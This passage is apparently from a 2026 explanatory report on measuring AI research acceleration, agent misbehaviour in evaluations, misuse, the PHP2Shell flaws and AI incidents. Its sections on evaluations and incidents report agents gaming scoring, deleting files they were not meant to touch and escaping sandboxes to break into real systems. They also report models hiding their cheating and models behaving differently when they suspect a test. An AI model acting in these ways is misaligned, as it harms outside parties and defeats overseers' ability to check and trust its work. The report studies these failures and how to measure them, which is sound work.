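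The published evidence alone supports some acceleration but leaves its size very uncertain. The case for a doubling depends on METR's judgement of what it saw. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence changed their minds. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

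### The policy's acceleration threshold

A doubling is also the level at which Anthropic has promised to treat acceleration as a distinct danger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing serious risks from its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

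- The company observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic came close to declaring the threshold met in August. In its public risk report, it described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's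 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. A few days later, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion and was not involved in the assessment.

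The two positions are closer than they sound, because METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the policy's threshold of 2. The policy's wording supports Cotra's reading, since Anthropic only has to expect a doubling and AI only has to be a plausible cause. But METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared the present with an average over 19 months, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate had been 18 points a year instead of 15, for example, the current rate of 29 points a year would be a speedup of only 1.6. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to establish whether Anthropic's speedup is above or below 2.

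### Whether bottlenecks will limit the speedup

Whatever the present speedup, the larger risk is that faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research further. The usual argument that this won't happen relies on Amdahl's law, which *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies to a well-known scenario of very fast progress. Once AI has sped up coding, the slower parts of research limit the overall pace. Experiments need chips, training runs take time, and people have to choose what to try and check the results. Anthropic names human review of code as a likely bottleneck, along with supplies of computing power and energy. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the atomic bomb would still have taken more than half as long to build.

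Cotra starts from the same bottlenecks but concludes that AI must already be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements. If each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, doubling total growth from two units to four while compute still contributes one requires three units from software. Software must therefore improve 3 times as fast. If software normally contributes two-thirds of growth, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for this multiple.

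Software improvements in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

√(research work × experimental compute)

With no extra compute, making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much research work. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner, which adds to the work needed. Cotra's rough estimate is therefore 10 times as much work, with wide uncertainty.

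In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated their own speedup from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In the version of the model where compute and software normally contribute equally, a twelvefold gain in research work makes software improve about 3.5 times as fast (√12) and overall progress 2.2 times as fast. This agrees with Cotra's figure, so a twelvefold personal speedup and a twofold overall one are compatible, but the agreement confirms neither. A fourfold gain would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast, which is also within METR's range.

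Progress keeps accelerating only if each new generation of models speeds up research by more than the work needed for the next one grows. Suppose each generation makes research 1.5 times faster. If the next generation takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, it arrives in 87% of the time (1.3/1.5), and the intervals between generations keep shrinking. If it takes 1.8 times as much work, it needs 20% longer and the acceleration fades. A bottleneck has a similar effect because it reduces how much each new generation speeds up research.

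Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that research is about to stall, but outsiders cannot assess the finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Lifland and colleagues were persuaded enough to forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In *Where I stand on RSI*, written before METR's report, Lambert (2026) is more sceptical of alarm from inside the companies, arguing that their competitive culture amplifies any concern about AI and that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule.

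Amdahl's law implies that AI research will keep accelerating only if AI takes over more of the slow work, especially deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested this ability on 129 real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's answer was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. The increase suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was poor. By October, according to METR, AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts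 of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

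## How models behave under test, and what tests miss

As people hand more research and other work to AI agents, more depends on how the agents behave when nobody checks each step, which ability tests do not measure.

To measure a behavioural tendency, evaluators give the model an ordinary task that leaves it an opening to cheat or exceed its permissions. They repeat the task many times because the model's behaviour varies from run to run. They then judge whether the unwanted behaviour occurred in each run and calculate the share of runs in which it did.

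### Cheating and leaving the sandbox

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that includes cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary agent tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary or reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

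The table combines rates from Gray Swan's own pages with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
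| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model with a rate of 8% might cheat in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or it might cheat occasionally in all 25. A customer could work around the cheating in the first case by keeping the model away from certain tasks, but not in the second.

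AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time in the institute's cyber tests, and that stronger models showed no clear tendency to do so more or less often. AISI concludes that how a developer trains a model has a large influence on how often it cheats.

Anthropic uses a test called Siren to measure whether models exceed their permissions. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how each test sandbox has a deliberate weakness, while something outside it would help with the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency, but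 they never include an order or permission to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first to protect real systems, and the models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable belief that this was allowed. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for the use of outside credentials or files, and these figures appear to come from the same test.

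| Behaviour | Mythos 5 | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside, or trying to | not given | 21–32% |
| Using credentials or files from outside | 39% | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2), 3.3% (Opus 5.5) |
| Using outside resources without good reason to think it was allowed | 25.8% | 0.6–1.6% |

Mythos 5.2 improved greatly on Mythos 5 on both measures that cover the two models. But the rate for Mythos 5.2 depends heavily on which behavior is counted. Anthropic could accurately report that the model reached outside in at least a fifth of cases, or that it used outside credentials or files in about one in thirty.

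### Why different scenarios give incomparable rates

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Mythos 5.2's 3.1% come from tests with different tasks, temptations and definitions of failure, so the lower figure is not evidence that Astra behaves better.

How often a model cheats can depend more on how strongly the task tempts it than on which model is tested. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The older o1-preview tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs. Because the models could win only by cheating, a winnable game would probably have produced much lower rates. In another case, a configuration error led AISI to set a model an impossible task. The model tried so persistently to cheat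 that it attempted to get into AISI's evaluation systems and triggered a security alert.

Evaluators also calculate cheating rates from different totals. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports cheating in 37.1% of successful runs on a set of hacking tasks. Earlier audits of similar tasks found it in 3.4% of successful runs and, in an audit by NIST, in 0.3% of all records examined. If a model succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs and cheats in 20 of those successes, its cheating rate is 2% of all runs but 20% of successful runs.

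Rates are therefore most useful within a single test, for comparing models or successive versions of one model. Anthropic warns that Siren's rates are not the probabilities of seeing the same behavior in real use, because it designed the scenarios to tempt models.

### Four sources of error

Even within one test, several problems can push a result in a known direction. They affect measurements of ability and of behaviour differently.

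| Source of error | Measured ability | Measured rate of unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Usually too low |
| Test material seen in training | Too high | Usually too low |
| Undetected cheating on the grading | Too high | Too low |
| Recognition of a test | Uncertain, possibly too low | Usually too low, sometimes too high |

A score from weak elicitation is only a lower bound on a model's ability. Even good elicitation cannot give an upper bound if the test is saturated. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper bound on the model's ability.

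Eliciting a behavioural tendency means finding the circumstances in which it appears. Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 tasks under three sets of instructions. Kouremetis's measure of cheating, "cheat propensity", was 33.0% under the basic instructions and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. An evaluator who used only the strictest instructions would have reported about a quarter of the rate that users might see with ordinary instructions.

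**Test material seen in training.** If a model has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the questions and would get a fraction p of new questions right, its expected score is

score = c + (1 − c)p

With c = 20% and p = 60%, the score is 68%, which is eight percentage points too high. An agent with internet access can produce the same error during the test by looking up a published solution. In a behavioural test, the error usually makes a model look safer than it is, because a model trained on the scenarios may behave well in them without behaving any better elsewhere.

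**Cheating on the grading.** In Dreadnode's test under basic instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. The 26.1% figure may understate the models' ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in the worst case it can force evaluators to discard their results. Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable way to detect cheating. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge it and described it as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning either.

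Capable models often notice when a situation looks artificial. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

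The 96% figure does not show that suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, which Anthropic has tried to measure more directly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator examines the model's internal activity in each test transcript and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly awareness of the test influenced its behavior. A score of 6 or more means that awareness was linked to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

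cheema's complaint is that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cyber tests. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. A model that believes everything around it is simulated may take actions that it would avoid if it knew the targets were real.

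The same uncertainty affects the apparent improvement in newer models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of one AISI hacking test (21%, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 35%). Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but much of it may not if it came from that awareness.

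### Failures too rare for a test to find

A test can also miss a behaviour simply because it has too few runs. If a model fails with probability r on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − r)^n

If a behavior occurs at rate r, the probability of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − r)^n. To find the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence when the behavior never appears, an evaluator sets this probability to 5% and solves for r. For 100 runs, the answer is about 3%. In general, r is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

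| Runs with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A model that fails once in 10,000 runs will fail about 100 times a day if it is run a million times daily, yet a test of 100 runs has only a 1% chance of catching a failure. Rates this low occur in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports one kind of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs the company monitored. Whether 100 failures a day would be tolerable depends on how serious they are, since untidy files are a nuisance but deleted databases would be a serious problem.

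The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario are not. If a model either always or never fails in a given scenario, running 25 scenarios five times each provides 25 independent pieces of evidence, not 125. A perfect record is then consistent with a failure rate as high as 11% across similar scenarios, rather than 2.4%.

The useful sample can shrink further when a model recognizes that it is being tested. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion. Zero failures in those 40 runs would rule out only failure rates above about 7%, even though zero failures in all 1,000 would appear to rule out rates above 0.3%.

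Low rates are also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which is often another language model:

measured rate = true rate × share of real cases caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the judge catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. A true cheating rate of 50% would be measured as 40.5%, but a true rate of 0.5% would be measured as 1.4%, almost three times the true value. AISI treats the rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. That is reasonable if false alarms are rarer than missed cases, and AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. For a model with a rate near 1%, such as GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's test, a small number of false alarms could account for much of the result.

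### Remedies and how well they work

Evaluators' best-supported remedy for cheating by models is to read the record of each run. Dreadnode audited each of its 1,518 runs, and without the audit its 41.5% pass rate would have looked like a measure of ability. AISI manually reviews transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes. It believes no model has cheated successfully in its published results, but says it cannot guarantee this. Manual review is slow, and AISI worries that faster model releases will leave less time for it.

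Tests can also make cheating easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into programming tasks so that a program can tell when a model has used one. This avoids relying on human reviewers or language models, both of which make mistakes. But the automatic check can detect only planted shortcuts, so a model that finds a different one could still appear honest.

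Keeping test questions or tasks private, as Gray Swan and METR do, stops a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on similar ones.

Clear rules reduce unwanted behaviour, though not always. Under Dreadnode's strictest instructions, eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so one extra case of cheating raises its rate by more than four percentage points, and chance may explain some of the increases. In Siren, models made 68% to 96% fewer attempts to reach outside the sandbox when they were told what it was and what its limits were, and instructed to stop and report when they lacked permission. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting weaknesses and a check on each action before it runs. With all three measures, the rate of unjustified use fell to 0% for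 five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

These are good results for a company deciding how to deploy an agent, but they do not make the original measurement more accurate. If evaluators add careful instructions to a test and customers leave them out, the measured rate will be lower than the rate in use. Finding zero cases also does not establish that the rate is zero. Zero cases in 1,700 independent runs, for example, would still be consistent with a rate of about 0.2%.

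Making tests safer can make them less realistic. AISI had given models internet access in its cyber tests because real attackers have it, but it paused the riskiest of these tests after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. The limits should prevent some harm to outsiders and some cheating, but a model with fewer tools than an attacker would have may appear less capable than it is.

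Test recognition has the weakest remedies. Examining a model's internal activity can reveal a suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down, but not how the model would have behaved without it. cheema wants developers to estimate how much this suspicion changes behavior and publish the estimate. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

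To find rare failures, developers can search the records of runs they have already made. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth in a group of transcripts it had missed, from runs that also had internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter that passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and found no further cases as serious. The resulting rate of about one incident in 120 million transcripts is a poor estimate of the danger, because most of those runs had no route to the outside world. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, with the same kind of configuration error. Anthropic has raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents disclosed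 from cyber tests. It discussed the change in its August risk report.

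## Use, misuse and incidents after release

Anthropic found its four break-ins by searching the records of past runs, and developers can learn much else about a model only this way. Tests before release cannot measure how many people will use the model, what they will ask of it, how much freedom they will give it or how hard criminals will try to misuse it. OpenAI had to watch public forums for misuse of GPT-2. Providers of closed models can now see more because customers reach the models through the providers' servers, but each provider sees only how its own customers use its models.

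### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of contact between a model and the people or systems it could harm. The number of users is the simplest measure. For agents, it matters more how often they do something consequential, such as sending a message, spending money or running code on a live system, without anyone approving it:

unapproved actions = users × tasks per user × consequential actions per task × share without approval

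In a hypothetical example, a million people each give an agent five tasks a day, every task involves two consequential actions, and people approve 90% of those actions in advance. The agents then take a million unapproved actions a day. If the same people, using the same model, start approving only 60%, the number rises to four million, an increase that tests of the model would not detect.

How many people use a model, what they use it for, and how closely they supervise it are all hard to measure. The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of users, because one person may have several accounts and one business account may serve thousands of customers. A provider can sort conversations by type of task, but a thousand changes to hospital records may matter more than a million requests for recipes. Software can log whether a person clicked "approve", but someone who gets fifty requests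 a day may approve them without reading them. What an agent is allowed to do also matters, since an agent with a $20 spending limit can do less damage than one with access to a company's bank account.

Surveys can measure exposure without data from providers. In AISI's election survey, 32% of chatbot users amounted to 13% of eligible voters, which implies that about 41% of eligible British voters (13/32) were using chatbots in 2024.

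The provider of a closed model can ban an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model, but nobody can do this once people have downloaded an open-weight model. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how long a provider's safeguards can restrict the use of an ability. To estimate the lag, evaluators take an open-weight model's test score, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the months between the two releases. AISI's latest estimate, from mid-2026, is 4 to 7 months.

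A lag in months measures warning time, and the gap in ability it represents depends on the pace of progress. If AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks applies, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the closed models' time horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. With a doubling time of 8 months, it would be only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long.

The estimate also leaves out abilities that no open-weight model has matched yet, because evaluators can calculate a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. Those abilities may take longer than average to spread. Tuning open-weight models to popular benchmarks can also make the lag look shorter than it is.

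### Finding misuse in accounts and conversations

A provider can look for misuse in what people write and in account details, such as payment methods, times of use and links to accounts it has already banned. Reading every conversation would be impractical and a serious intrusion. To protect privacy, the provider can have a program label conversations by topic, remove names and show analysts only the totals for large groups. Staff then open individual conversations only when they have a specific reason for suspicion. But a lone attacker, or a group below the minimum size, won't appear in the totals.

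Requiring more than one warning sign before review reduces how much staff need to read. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are malicious, and an automatic filter flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. If 80% of malicious accounts and 0.5% of innocent ones also show a second, unrelated warning sign, requiring both leaves 72 malicious accounts and about 50 innocent ones. Analysts can review 122 accounts properly, but the other 28 malicious accounts will not reach them.

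Providers publish some of the misuse they find in threat reports, which are mostly case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has eight: three on scams, four on covert influence operations and one on what OpenAI calls "virtual targeting". The number of cases is a poor measure of how common misuse is, because it depends on how many investigators a company employs and which cases it chooses to publish.

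The details of a misuse case can be more informative than the number of cases, especially about whether the model gave people an ability they would otherwise have lacked. In one case of phishing and malicious code, OpenAI concluded that the users mainly wanted "incremental efficiency" in work they already did, and it saw no sign that the model took them beyond publicly documented techniques. This is evidence about marginal risk from real use, which trials with volunteers can only simulate. Such misuse can still do harm, since a criminal who works faster can reach more victims.

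No provider sees everything an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who asked ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware and also asked about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In another case, OpenAI could link an influence operation to a group it had banned the year before only because Anthropic had exposed the operation and published the details. If banned users move to an open-weight model, the provider's count of misuse falls even though the misuse continues.

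### Activity and reach

Counting what an influence campaign produces is easier than finding out whether anyone noticed it. OpenAI rates these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. A campaign at the low end of category 2 is active on several platforms, but there is little evidence that real people picked up its content. One campaign that OpenAI rated at this level had an account on X with 17,000 followers. The account was created in 2014, posted for three days under another name, and then was silent for almost a decade. OpenAI treated the follower count with caution because this pattern is typical of a hijacked account.

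Influence operations normally receive low ratings. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above 2. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against American data centres and reports finding no "meaningful breakout beyond its own activity".

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI disclosed two campaigns with much higher ratings on 8 October 2026. The figures in the table come from *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

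| Campaign | Activity | Evidence of reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, "Dark Clark" | A front research centre in Latin America; fake audio clips | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |
| Iranian, "Bogus Bylines" | At least seven fake journalists; almost 100 articles | About a dozen small to medium outlets; often few reactions | 4 |

The Iranian campaign produced a lot of material and got its articles into real publications, but readers often ignored them. The Russian campaign relied less on generated text and had more effect. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original work by local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group spread a fake recording of a water company employee saying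 that the government was about to cut off the capital's water supply, and the government issued a denial. Counting only AI-written articles would have missed the main effects of the Russian campaign, which was the more serious of the two.

Even a rating of 5 does not measure how many people changed their minds. An official denial is evidence that a government thought a rumour had spread, or feared that it would. During a crisis, a government may also deny a rumour sooner, regardless of how many people have heard it. Measuring belief would require a survey of people who had and had not heard the claim.

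The rise from 2 in 2024 to 5 in 2026 is not a reliable trend either, because it is based on two campaigns that OpenAI chose to report. Johnson notes that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks go above 1 or 2.

The way OpenAI traced the Russian campaign suggests that it catches groups more easily when they use ChatGPT for their internal reports. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), the operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which exposed campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. Those documents covered pay, hiring and firing, and led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably ran the research centre.

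### The PHP flaws: discovery, repair and attack

A useful indicator for software flaws is the time between discovery, repair and attack. AI can help both defenders and attackers find flaws faster, so the outcome depends on whether defenders can repair flaws as quickly as they are found.

In October 2026 this became urgent for PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). Two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. The dates below come from *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by The PHP Foundation, which supports the language; *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026); and *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026), the security company's log of attacks on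 its sensors.

| Date (2026) | Days after the working attack was reported | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | −12 | The security firm Calif starts an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | 0 | Calif reports a working attack |
| 17 October | 67 | Amazon's decoy servers record the first known attack attempt |
| 20 October | 70 | Word of the flaws leaks online |
| 21 October | 71 | PHP releases the fix |
| 28 October | 78 | GreyNoise sees the first success against its own test servers |

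A PHP developer noticed the underlying problem in 2024, about two years before it was repaired. Nobody knew how to exploit it then, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The audit, which OpenAI paid for and which used an AI model, showed within 12 days that the weakness could be exploited. The repair came 71 days after the working attack.

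OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. When several teams find the same flaw within two weeks, an attacker could plausibly find it too, so keeping it secret is a weak defence.

The first known attack attempt came four days before the fix. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaw, or whether the early attempts would have worked on a real system. It argues that organisations should measure repair times in hours, because attackers now act sooner than the usual deadlines of 7 or 30 days assume. A published fix protects only the servers whose owners install it, so installation time matters as much as repair time.

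Attack attempts grew quickly. Riley reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that night. These counts measure activity, not the harm from successful break-ins. By 28 October, GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 internet addresses and two successes, both from one address. The security company Defiant had found no confirmed break-in among more than 5 million websites by 22 October.

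The most serious known harm came from a much smaller operation. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that China-linked hackers used the flaw against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. If this single report is right, the number of attempts, which was in the millions, was a poor predictor of where the damage would occur.

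Whittaker concluded on 30 October that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still asked whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The low number of known break-ins doesn't show which it was, because the response to the warning may have prevented others. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the fix. Comparing break-ins on servers fixed early with those on servers fixed late would be a better test than the total.

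The case also suggests monitoring how much work defenders can handle. Between 1 July and 21 October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. If AI speeds up discovery and the number of reports grows faster than the team, repairs could slow down.

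### What counts as an incident

The number of AI incidents depends heavily on how "incident" is defined. The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, from a hazard, in which it plausibly could. A narrow definition leaves out near misses, which are often the earliest warning, but a broad one produces huge totals that mix trivial events with dangerous ones.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These included successful and failed attempts to get around restrictions, in real use and in tests, some of which were designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most caused no known harm outside the companies.

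A large total of incidents can come from a low rate. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test whose tasks could not be solved from inside it. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. Mills reports that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a large total partly reflects how much they test.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely mainly on news stories, so they over-represent events that are visible, unusual or close to journalists. Mandatory reports can cover events that never reach the news. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and it has to judge whether an event is serious enough. Anyone combining the two sources has to remove duplicates, since one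 event can lead to several news stories and an official report.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills reports that hundreds of agents had coordinated to get a better result on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the most severe incident OpenAI had seen.

Anthropic made its own disclosure about a week later, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Sinkewicz's *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company announced the first three of its four break-ins on 30 July. In August, Ofonagoro's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) described a similar incident involving Meta and reported that all three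 companies had used the same outside testing firm.

If the three cases did share a testing firm, that firm's mistakes may have contributed to all of them. The cases would then not be independent, which would make them weaker evidence of how often models in general break out of tests. They would also be stronger evidence that one weak supplier can put several developers at risk.

The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model, so monitoring that starts at release would have missed it. In September, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed more cases, in which the company's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Altman said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Incidents can therefore become public well after they happen, and a sudden rise in disclosures may reflect a search through old records.

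### Rates and totals

A count of incidents is hard to interpret without the amount of use behind it. In this invented example, incidents double while use triples.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 200 | Doubled |
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | Tripled |
| Incidents per million uses | 10 | 6.7 | Down by a third |
| Total harm, if each incident does equal harm | 100 units | 200 units | Doubled |

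A developer who says the model has become safer per use and a regulator who says it is doing more harm could both be right. The incident rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the model, but the total matters more to a hospital or police force that has to deal with the consequences. If the number of incidents doubled, the average incident would have to become half as serious for total harm to stay level.

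The choice of denominator can reverse the trend in incident rates. Suppose incidents rise from 10 to 20 per million tasks, while agents go from taking 50 actions per task to 200. The rate per task doubles, but the rate per action halves, from 0.2 to 0.1 per million. The rate per action indicates how reliable each step is, but a customer who hands over a whole task bears the risk per task.

Providers know how much people use their models, but outsiders often know only about the incidents. Dividing public incidents by an estimate of use combines two uncertain numbers. If the estimate is half the true figure, the calculated incident rate is twice the true rate.

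### Why a quiet record is weak evidence of safety

An incident enters the record only if someone notices it, recognises the part that AI played and reports it:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share of those reported

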